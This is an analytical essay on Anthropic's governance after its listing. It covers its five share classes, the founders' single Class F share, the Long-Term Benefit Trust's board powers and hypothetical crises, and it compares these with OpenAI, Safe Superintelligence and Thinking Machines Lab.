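The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, lists five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
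| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and has no vote on general matters | None |

The general vote covers matters a company puts to its shareholders as a body, such as mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of directors. At Anthropic, it excludes the directors the Trust elects.

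Class N shares let a partner own a large part of Anthropic without gaining any say over it, and they generally convert to Class A if the partner sells them to an outsider. The company's own Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of all the stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the $1.5tn valuation that the press expected, the fund's stake would be worth about $75bn. The fund has no votes, and the Trust has votes but no money. The OpenAI Foundation has both, so its directors have an endowment at stake in a dispute, unlike Anthropic's trustees.

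Class E stock is new, and it separates employees' votes from their pay, which comes through the company's equity plans. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their way by threatening to move to Microsoft together. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on some questions, but they would lose it if they carried out a similar threat.

### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

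The votes attached to the Class F share are not a fixed number. They rise and fall with the number of Class A shares. Let V be the votes of all the Class A shares in existence and F the votes of the Class F share. F has to equal 50.1% of the total, so:

F / (F + V) = 0.501, which gives F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 V

If there are 12 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 3 billion Class A shares to pay for data centres, bringing the total to 15 billion, the Class F share's votes rise to about 15.06 billion and the founders still have 50.1% of the votes. The same thing happens when Amazon sells Class N shares to an outsider and those shares become Class A.

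The percentage is of all outstanding votes, including those of shareholders who never vote. If the holders of only 60% of Class A shares voted, the founders' single share would carry about 63% of the votes cast.

Founders of listed technology companies more often keep control through shares with extra votes, typically ten each. Their control shrinks as the company issues more ordinary shares. For example, founders with 1 billion ten-vote shares, alongside 9 billion ordinary shares held by others, have 10 billion of 19 billion votes, or 53%. If the company issues 3 billion more ordinary shares, they have 45%. Gifts can reduce their control even more, because ten-vote shares usually drop to one vote when they change hands. If the same founders instead gave away 80% of their original holding, they would have about 17% of the vote.

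Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing any control. According to Lichtenberg, a founder keeps a say over the share even after giving away 98% of their stock.

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings as of 30 September 2026 at 241 million to 245 million each, or about 1.7 billion in total, including certain stock options. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, the founders own about 10% of it, and their actual share of the general vote is at least 55%. Each founder's stake would be worth around $21bn at the expected valuation. Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal to lose if the share price falls, which matters when Anthropic presents both groups as guardians of a public purpose.

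### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of their job or how many Class A shares they hold. A majority decides, so four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. The chief executive therefore needs the support of three other founders, unlike at Meta, where one founder holds the controlling votes.

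If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A. If 60% of Class A votes support a proposal and 40% oppose it, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so Class A decides the result, as it would if the Class F share did not exist.

Deadlocks should be rare while there are seven members, because a yes-or-no vote can't tie unless somebody abstains. They become more likely when a founder leaves and the number is even. In a deadlock, the founders' own Class A shares count like anyone else's, but Dario Amodei also votes Anthropic shares owned by charities, under two irrevocable proxies included in the exhibits. The proxies hardly matter while the Class F share settles every general vote, but they would matter in a deadlock or once that share is gone.

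The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave control to the Trust and had no founder share. The company added one, Class F, in a later amendment, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a lawyer who compared the seven drafts. Anthropic's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted from the filing in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

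Ordinary market practice explains the share better than Altman's firing does. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founders also have good reason to arrange control before their company goes public. Cloudflare's founders are in court in Delaware because they tried to add it seven years after the company's listing, and a shareholder is suing over a similar change at Meta. If the 2023 crisis had been the motive, Anthropic's founders would probably have asked for protection in the first draft.

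### Who sits on the board

The board had seven seats on 7 October 2026, according to loops. The table shows who fills each kind of seat under the prospectus rules.

| Director | Role | Who elects the seat after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Class F and Class A |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Class F and Class A |
| Yasmin Razavi | Elected by the investors before the listing | Class F and Class A |
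| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | The Trust |
| Vacant on 7 October | | The Trust |

Class F and Class A vote together on the first three seats, so in practice four founders can fill all of them. Investors who held preferred stock used to elect Razavi's seat by themselves, but they have lost that right, and new investors get no similar one. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

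The Trust elects the other four directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they elect could do so by four votes to three if all the seats were full. The founders could not prevent this with their 50.1%, since shareholders do not vote on who runs the company, but they could keep him on the board after his dismissal.

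Daniela Amodei is president and chair, as Greg Brockman was at OpenAI in 2023. Companies whose chair is an executive usually name a lead independent director, who can call meetings of the outside directors without management. Hastings has that role at Anthropic, and the Trust appointed him to the board.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no founders or employees, unlike the first version of OpenAI's committee, which included Altman. But OpenAI's committee can now halt a release, and a Reuters report on the filing, carried by The Standard, mentions no such power for Anthropic's.

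Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies are exempt from some rules, including the requirement that independent directors handle nominations. The Standard attributes this status to the Trust's power over the board. The Legal 500 attributes it to the Class F share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemption would apply from the first day of trading. Either might be enough. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee. This makes little difference to outside shareholders' say in elections, because the Trust already chooses four directors and the founders can choose the rest. The committee's work on governance rules is a greater concern, since these committees often deal with executives' conflicts of interest.

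The trustees have also changed again. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists him with Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke but does not mention Cuéllar, who had apparently left within a year of joining. The fifth seat was empty. Stubbs is probably better equipped than his colleagues to question technical claims, but Anthropic describes a body with expertise in AI safety among other fields, and none of the four has made a career in it. The membership supports the view of Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

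### What shareholders and suppliers can still do

Class A shareholders cannot win a vote, but they can go to court. The $2m holding that lets a shareholder of a listed PBC sue over its public benefit is about one share in every 750,000 at a valuation of $1.5tn. Many investors will probably qualify, and smaller ones can form a group to reach the limit, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

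Such a case could be hard to win. CNA reports that Anthropic told investors the law protects its directors from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider each of the interests a PBC has to balance. There are few court rulings on these duties, but one from 2026 frees a PBC from the duty to get the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. A bidder with a high offer therefore could not easily argue in court that Anthropic's directors had to accept it.

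The balancing duty also applies to Anthropic's safety decisions, so its directors may weigh lost sales against the risk of a release. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions. However, a majority of Anthropic's directors answer to trustees who may prefer caution. Compared with OpenAI, Anthropic therefore relies less on rules about how directors decide and more on rules about who chooses them.

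Anthropic's suppliers have contracts with it rather than votes. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42bn of notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash for the rent on its chips. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Google can tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding also depends on milestones, though Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake. Anthropic blacked out many of the prices and targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800bn. None of this gives a supplier a board seat, and Microsoft did not have one at OpenAI in November 2023 either.

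### Can anyone overrule the Trust?

The 2023 failsafe let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The certificate from when Anthropic was private, which AI Lab Watch obtained, had two routes for changing the Trust's rights. One required 85% of the general vote, excluding the Trust's shares. The other required approval from separate groups, including 50% of the first main investors' Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. By September 2026, converting Class T into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several share classes as well as the Trust's consent, loops found.

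Those rules were for a company with preferred stock, which normally turns into common stock at a listing. Mowshowitz reads the new filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If he is right, the Trust will keep its board majority only as long as the founders and employees allow it.

According to the prospectus cover, the founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to matters that go to stockholders generally and to directors other than the Class T directors. The founders cannot use it to remove Hastings or fill a seat that belongs to the Trust. They also cannot rewrite the Trust's charter rights on their own, because Delaware law gives the holders of a class of stock their own vote on an amendment that would harm the special rights of that class, and the Trust is the only holder of Class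 T.

An override therefore has to work through something the Trust's own terms already allow, such as a clause that lets particular holders amend the trust agreement or end the Class T share. The cover leaves room for such a clause. The Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and Class E votes on "certain limited matters", which the cover does not list. Giving employees a class of stock with no economic rights makes most sense if Anthropic wanted their consent to something specific, and changes to the Trust are an obvious candidate. So Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the cover alone does not establish it. Neither the cover nor the list of conclusions in which he makes the claim gives a percentage for an override.

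The required percentage matters a lot. A popular leadership could easily meet a rule requiring four founders and a bare majority of Class E, given that about 97% of OpenAI's staff signed in support of Altman's return. A rule requiring six founders and 85% of Class E would leave the Trust fairly secure. How Anthropic distributes Class E votes also matters, since a company can give each employee one vote or give senior employees more.

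The Class F share lets the founders block any override of the Trust that needs a majority of the general vote, whatever the exact threshold. They have about 55% of that vote, and everyone else has 45%. With only their ordinary votes, the founders would have about 10%, and the other shareholders could end the Trust against their wishes even under the old 85% rule. To reach 85% now, the founders would need another 30 points, or about two-thirds of the remaining Class A votes.

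Amazon, Google and public shareholders therefore lost any chance they had of removing the Trust that way. The trustees are safer from investors than they were in 2023, but their security now depends mainly on the seven people whose company they are supposed to oversee.

### After the founders

The Class F share has no end date, but it lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, which would require five to leave. Departures before then concentrate control, because a majority of the remaining members directs the same 50.1% of the general vote in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Three people would control that vote if five members remained, and two would if only three remained.

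Once the share is gone, Class A will hold the entire general vote. Mowshowitz expects that the Trust "will run Anthropic once enough founders leave". The Trust already elects the majority of the board, so the change would be in the opposition it faces. No group could block shareholders' decisions by itself any more, and if the override needs the founders' votes, the Trust would no longer face that threat either.

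Anthropic has prepared a further defence for that period. The Standard reports that the company's board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Shareholders will elect one group each year. Many companies once used these staggered boards to slow hostile bidders, who could otherwise replace every director at one annual meeting. Most large American companies have since moved to electing all directors every year, which makes them more responsive to shareholders.

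Staggering board elections adds little protection at first, because the Trust controls four of the seven seats. If one of the other three seats came up for election each year, an investor who had bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual meetings to win them all, and would still have only a minority on the board.

Staggered elections would matter more if the Class T share also ended. Class A shareholders would then presumably elect all seven directors. If the seats were split into groups of three, two and two, a bidder could win at most three at the first meeting and would have to wait a year for a majority. The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic included provisions for its loss to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone who did not care about the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions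 on the company's public benefit purpose. But only shareholders, including the bidder, could then enforce that duty.

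## Could Anthropic's trust succeed where OpenAI's board failed?

Anthropic's trustees, founders and employees all have formal powers that had no counterpart at OpenAI in 2023. The two cases below are hypothetical versions of the events of that November under the rules Anthropic has had since its listing, meant to test how much these powers would matter in a crisis. Nothing public suggests that Dario Amodei has misled his directors or that the trustees have ever tried to stop a release.

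### Thought experiment: the directors stop trusting the chief executive

Suppose that in early 2027 two senior executives show Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, messages suggesting that Amodei lied to the board about a safety test. Hastings can call the outside directors together without management. Lead independent directors do this routinely, so the meeting need not alert anybody. The trustees might hear about it later. They don't sit on the board, and directors have to keep the company's confidences, so the trustees would probably depend on their written right to ask Anthropic for information, and they would need to know there was something to ask about.

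In 2023 the four OpenAI directors apparently removed Altman and Brockman from the board first, which left nobody to object. Anthropic's directors could not do the same, because directors of a Delaware company with shareholders cannot remove one another, and the shareholders who fill Amodei's seat are in practice the founders. Delaware law also requires every director's consent before a board can act without a meeting, so Hastings would have to call a meeting, which Amodei could attend. Amodei could then answer the accusation, a chance that critics of the old OpenAI board thought it owed Altman. He would also have time to rally support, which is what Toner and Sutskever had feared Altman would do.

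Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell hold seats that the Trust fills. Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi hold seats that shareholders fill. The prospectus gives the Trust a majority of the seven seats, but the Trust cannot appoint or remove its fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) credits the Trust with four directors and does not mention this condition. The Associated Press account is more specific, and it would explain why Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

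The fourth seat was empty in October. If it were still empty, the vote would probably be three to three and the motion would fail. If Amodei agreed not to vote, it would pass three to two. If the seat were filled, the seventh director would cast the deciding vote, and that person would have needed the founders' approval to join the board.

The Trust's directors may also lack the votes for some decisions. Fried and Reiter found that under the charter in force before the listing, some board decisions needed the vote of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors. The Trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%, so they would have needed a fifth vote. Anthropic had not published the list of decisions this covered. The rule may no longer apply, because investors usually give up such rights when a company lists.

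Even if the motion passed, a director could later change sides, as Sutskever did at OpenAI within three days. If Liddell did so, the trustees could replace him with someone who still supported the decision. OpenAI had no separate body that could do this. The fifth trustee seat is empty, however, and the four trustees known to be serving could split two to two. The founders could not fill the Trust's seats themselves. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter read, enlarging the board would also require the Trust's consent, unless the Trust elected at least half of the new directors.

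The founders could, however, keep Amodei on the board after his dismissal. Unlike Altman, who was excluded from OpenAI's board meetings during the weekend after his firing, Amodei would attend every meeting about his replacement, alongside his sister, the company's chair.

The founders could also challenge the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right that they and the employees together can overrule it, Amodei's supporters would not need to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did, because they could hold a vote. Employees who left for a competitor would also lose their votes, which gives them a reason to stay and oppose the Trust.

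A mass move to another company would also be harder to finance. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25bn when investors valued OpenAI at $86bn. At the closing price on 20 November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5tn, so a proportional cost would be around $440bn. This crude estimate assumes that Anthropic's staff hold a similar share of the company in unvested stock, but it suggests that no rival could quickly promise to compensate everyone in full.

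The result depends mostly on the founders. The seven founders have stayed united since they left OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times notes. If they stood by Amodei, the Trust's directors would probably lose the vote, or win it and have to run a company whose founders wanted them gone. If four of the seven turned against him, the Class F share would be on the Trust's side, the seventh director would be easier to persuade, and Amodei would have no lawful way back. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 even though the founders were split, but under Anthropic's rules a similar split would probably be enough for the dismissal to hold.

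### Thought experiment: the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose the trustees read the company's safety report on a new model and conclude that the model is too dangerous to release, but the directors they elected disagree.

It is unclear whether the directors would have to approve the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for management to defer to the board on such decisions. At OpenAI the chief executive also decides first, but the Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. The Trust has no similar power. It has a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter, but an ordinary product release does not appear to be one. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI",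 but for a single model the Trust can only give advice and change directors.

The trustees could replace Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell with three people who shared their view, which would give them three votes out of seven. They could not remove the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent, and if that seat were empty the board would split three to three. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, and he would not obviously have one here. If that rule survived the listing, the company would release the model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, was describing this kind of problem when he told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

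The new directors could not simply follow orders either. The law protects a PBC's directors only when their decisions are informed, and a director who voted to halt a release on their first day would struggle to show that they were. The trustees would also need three willing candidates at short notice, and they once took ten months to fill a single seat. They could prepare by keeping a list of people who already know the company's safety work.

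The old directors might have had respectable reasons for refusing. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8bn, up 45% in three months. If the next quarter's growth depended entirely on the new model, a three-month delay would cost about $7.6bn in sales. Anthropic's directors may weigh that loss in a safety decision, whereas OpenAI's would have to ignore it. Anthropic's trustees may weigh it too, because the Trust has the same three purposes as the company, one of which is stockholders' financial interests. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees and directors could always put profit first.

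The trustees' best source of leverage would be publicity. If they removed three well-known directors at once, Anthropic would have to tell the market within days, and journalists would ask why. If a director resigned over a disagreement with the company, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement in a public filing. Gadinis expects such disclosure to matter as much as the formal rules. The threat of publicity might persuade management to wait a few weeks for more tests. But the trustees could probably carry it out only once, and it would be less useful in an argument over evidence that neither side could publish.

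OpenAI's present rules are stronger on this question because Kolter's committee can say no to a release. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the company did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was not sure was safe. A power to delay a release, held by the trustees or by the directors they elect, would serve that aim much better than a power to replace the board.

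### The two bodies compared

The table compares the Trust with the board that dismissed Altman.

| | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Anthropic's Trust, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly what Altman, Sutskever and Murati passed on | A written right to ask for information, and safety reports before releases under the 2025 policy |
| Financial independence | Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors and the mission might conflict | No trustee has a stake, but Anthropic pays the Trust's expenses |
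| Distance from daily management | Half the directors were executives, and the board appointed the chief executive | No trustee is an executive, and the Trust acts through the directors it elects |
| Suppliers that own shares | Microsoft | Amazon, Google and Broadcom, among others |
| Accountability | The directors elected one another | The trustees elect one another, and founders and employees may be able to overrule them |

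The Trust has much better rights to information, but the trustees have to know what to ask for. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, so they could easily read a long report without noticing that management had left out a test. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus confirms that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company. If those evaluators reported to the trustees as well as to management, the trustees would have the independent source of information that OpenAI's directors lacked.

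The Trust's rule on financial stakes is at least as strict as OpenAI's was. But the trustees are less independent than they seem, because the Trust has almost no money. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives it a modest amount for its expenses. Trustees who wanted to hire their own engineers would have to ask the company they were checking to pay for them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned firms suggesting that keeping a foundation's directors separate from the managers of its business protects the business from the profit motive. Anthropic's arrangement does better here than OpenAI's, where nearly the same people sit on both boards. But distance from management can also make the trustees too slow to intervene. In the release case, the company could already have carried out its decision by the time the trustees had replaced enough directors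 to change it.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have picked their successors since. Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and he noted that the founders' involvement could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. But a trustee who behaves badly can do less damage than an OpenAI director could.

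### What Amazon and Google could do

Microsoft's power in 2023 came from being OpenAI's cloud provider, its largest investor and a possible employer for its staff. Amazon and Google are in much the same position at Anthropic. Both supply computing, own large stakes and compete with it in AI, but neither can vote on who runs the company.

Anthropic needs its investors' money less than OpenAI needed Microsoft's. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but links to the final prospectus, reports that Google bought about $10bn of stock at the listing. That purchase cut the further financing Anthropic could request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20bn to $10bn. Anthropic expected to keep about $117bn from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Mowshowitz counted $131bn in hand before that, for a total of about $248bn. If Google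 withheld its remaining $10bn, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 4% of that cash.

Amazon may have more money left to withhold. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a vendor's reconstruction published months before the real filing, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33bn, some of which depends on milestones, but does not separate out what Amazon has already paid.

Anthropic's dependence on its computing suppliers is more serious. It has promised to spend roughly $800bn on computing capacity, more than three times its cash, and it cannot quickly replace a large supplier. A supplier that wanted a dismissed chief executive back could put pressure on Anthropic without cutting off service, by delivering new capacity slowly or stalling when Anthropic wanted better terms. Many of the contract terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much room the suppliers have to do this.

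Competition and their own finances would discourage Amazon and Google from withholding capacity. If one withheld it, the other could gain by supplying it. Withholding it would also hurt their own results, since Augment cites a report in *Fortune* that roughly half of both companies' recent gains in AI profits came from raising the book value of their Anthropic stakes. With that much at risk, they would want a quick settlement more than a particular chief executive. In 2023, though, a quick settlement meant bringing Altman back, and Microsoft pushed for it before it had heard the board's reasons. Amazon and Google might do the same for Amodei, particularly if his co-founders backed him.

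Broadcom, already a supplier and potential lender to Anthropic, also became a shareholder on 20 November, when it bought about $1bn of the company's stock, according to Zinner. The Trust's designers denied suppliers a vote, but suppliers have kept buying shares and will still expect Anthropic to listen to them.

Public shareholders are a new source of pressure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it spends billions. Shareholders can't remove a director, but if the share price halved after a dismissal, every employee with stock would see the loss within the hour, and Anthropic would find it harder to raise the rest of the money it owes for computing.

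### The critics

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *AI Lab Watch*, made the best-known case against the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. The listing partly resolved these objections. Anthropic has now filed the Trust's agreement, and Amazon, Google and the public can no longer outvote the founders in a general vote. His last point still stands because there is no public example of the Trust prevailing over opposition, and the stockholders it would have to defy are now mainly the founders.

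Before the listing, a business ethics professor reached a similar conclusion on an online forum, in *What should I say publicly about accountability*. The professor called the Trust the best mechanism left for holding a lab's founders to their mission, admitted this was faint praise, and worried that founder control might in effect outweigh it.

The Harvard chapter's criticism is broader because it concerns staff and suppliers with large equity stakes. Anthropic's listing rules address the suppliers' votes but not their contracts. For employees, Anthropic has done the opposite, using Class E to give them a formal vote. If that vote includes the power to overrule the Trust, Anthropic has formalized the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. A vote does have advantages over an open letter, since it has a known threshold and people may be able to cast it in private.

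In a November 2026 podcast, Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). In 2023 Tallarita had wanted limits on both investors and executives. Anthropic has done half of this. It has severely limited its investors, but it has given two executives and their five co-founders a majority of the general vote.

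Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust suits good governance better than AI safety matters much more when trustees must decide whether a model is safe than when they must decide whether a chief executive has lied. A former head of the Federal Reserve is well suited to judging a chief executive, which takes judgement about people, experience of institutions and the nerve to act. Assessing a model takes technical knowledge or technical staff, and the trustees have little of either. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If so, trustees who demanded an expensive delay would be asking for something the company had not led its new shareholders to expect.

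Fried and Reiter worry that a mission's guardians will do too much, but they rate that risk much lower at Anthropic because its guardians have fewer powers and, before the listing, a large majority of stockholders could dismiss them. They also predict that stockholders would rarely use that power when humanity was really in danger, because they would fear public criticism or government action. That argument is reassuring for a clear emergency, but most disputes about safety will be less clear, and people who stand to gain from a release will easily believe that the trustees are being unreasonable.

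### The case for the Trust

The main defence of the Trust is that control through elections makes a sudden rupture less likely. The Trust gained its seats over several years, and its directors sit on one board with the founders and the investors' former nominee. A disagreement can surface in the choice of a director long before anyone proposes a dismissal. TheWrap observed in 2023 that the Trust's directors would have duties to shareholders but would not easily forget who had nominated them and why. If this influence works, outsiders will see very little of it, which makes the defence hard to test. The Trust's slow appointments don't help, since the directors who were supposed to exert this influence were not in place for long periods.

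Anthropic's filing also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times. NDTV Profit reports another warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were deceived, which should help the company in court. They would do less to keep shareholders calm, since OpenAI had warned its investors too, and they still campaigned for Altman's return within a day of his firing.

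The Trust therefore addresses much of the legitimacy reading. A chief executive would get notice and a hearing, investors know the rules, no small group can remove the board by signing a document, and the people who choose the directors are separate from the people who run the company. It does not settle who holds the trustees to account. It also leaves the weak-board reading mostly unaddressed, since the Trust cannot be sure of a board majority, cannot halt a release, and may be subject to a vote of the people it oversees. It would probably do better than OpenAI's board against a chief executive whose own co-founders had lost faith in him. Against seven united founders, it would have fewer formal powers than OpenAI's directors had when they lost in 2023.

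## What structures did newer AI labs choose?

Three people at the centre of the November 2023 crisis later founded AI labs. Ilya Sutskever, who supported Altman's dismissal and then changed sides, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's first interim chief executive, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Emmett Shear, who replaced her, co-founded Softmax, a small company that studies how AI agents learn to cooperate. All three had seen OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive and then come under pressure from staff and investors to reverse the decision.

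Sutskever and Murati adopted neither OpenAI's nonprofit structure nor Anthropic's Trust for their new labs. The crisis may have taught founders to keep control for themselves. Another possible explanation is that investors were so eager to back these two founders that they agreed to whatever terms they asked for.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until they had done so. In their founding statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), they claimed that "our team, investors, and business model are all aligned" on this goal and promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

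Operating without products is a limited approach to governance. OpenAI's board had to supervise a company with paying customers, a partner that sold its models, and employees waiting for a share sale. A lab without products has no customers to disappoint and no revenue to lose when it delays something. But agreement among the founders and investors in 2024 does not determine who decides if the investors become impatient.

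Business Day (2024) reports that SSI has a "regular for-profit structure" and contrasts this with the OpenAI structure that "made Altman's removal possible". The reporter, not Sutskever, draws this contrast. It is only partly right, because an ordinary company's board can also dismiss its chief executive, and investors on such boards often do. Fan and Nguyen cite a 2007 court ruling about NetScaler, a start-up in which the venture firm Sequoia, also an investor in SSI, ended up with 60% of the shares and the founder with 3%.

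Whether anyone could remove Sutskever therefore depends on how SSI has divided its votes. Bloomberg estimated his stake at $6.75bn in July 2026, about a fifth of the company at the previous year's $32bn valuation. With one vote per share, he would need allies to win a shareholder vote. But founders often hold shares with extra votes, and if he does, a fifth of the equity could be enough to win. He also confirmed at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that he had about $7bn of OpenAI equity, so SSI's chief executive has about as much money in a competitor as in his own lab. Independent directors are supposed to watch for this kind of conflict.

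SSI's first chief executive, Gross, was also a partner in NFDG, one of the venture firms that put $1bn into the company in September 2024, so he represented both the company and one of its owners. In June 2025 SSI turned down a takeover offer from Meta, and Gross left on 29 June to join Meta. Sutskever then wrote to staff and investors that he was "now formally CEO", that Levy was president and that the technical team "continues to report to me" (SSI, 2025).

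The change caused none of the upheaval that followed Altman's dismissal. Judging by the wording of the message, this seems to be because Sutskever had run the research all along. His reputation was also the main reason investors valued a company with no product at $32bn. Gross's exit shows that SSI could lose a chief executive who was not its most important person, but it doesn't show what would happen if the directors fell out with Sutskever.

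SSI has since become more dependent on suppliers. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made what it called a "substantial investment" in the lab, which Bloomberg put at $5bn. This exceeds the roughly $3bn SSI had raised in its two earlier large rounds. The deal also gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest chips and should raise its computing power about tenfold. Until then the lab had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

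The switch shows that a lab without customers can change suppliers, which OpenAI could not have done over a weekend in 2023. But SSI's new supplier is also one of its biggest investors, as Microsoft was at OpenAI. Nvidia is not known to have offered jobs to SSI's staff, and it sells chips to all of SSI's rivals, so it has less reason than Microsoft had to take a side in a dispute over who runs the lab. Nvidia said it had unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research before investing, but it was assessing an investment, not the lab's safety.

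### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's company appears to be a public benefit corporation, though the source, Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, is a weak one copied from Wikipedia. The terms on how its directors vote are more interesting.

In April 2025 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* described documents that Murati's company had shown to potential investors. The documents gave her as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one, so she would keep a majority even if investors gained more seats. With four other directors, for example, she would have five of the nine votes.

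Murati's vote, like the single share held by Anthropic's seven founders, grows with the number of votes against it, so nobody can dilute it. But the founders' share counts in shareholder votes, whereas Murati's extra votes count on the board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. If Altman had held such a vote in November 2023, he would have had six of eleven votes and kept his job even if all five other directors had voted against him.

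Shareholders can normally get round a board by electing a new one. The reported terms make this difficult too. According to Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. If that team owns a fraction x of the company and everyone else owns 1 − x, the team has a majority when:

100x > 1 − x, which gives x > 1/101

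The founders could sell 99% of the company and still outvote all the other shareholders. Those votes belong to the founding team rather than to Murati alone, so on paper her co-founders were the only group that might have been able to remove her.

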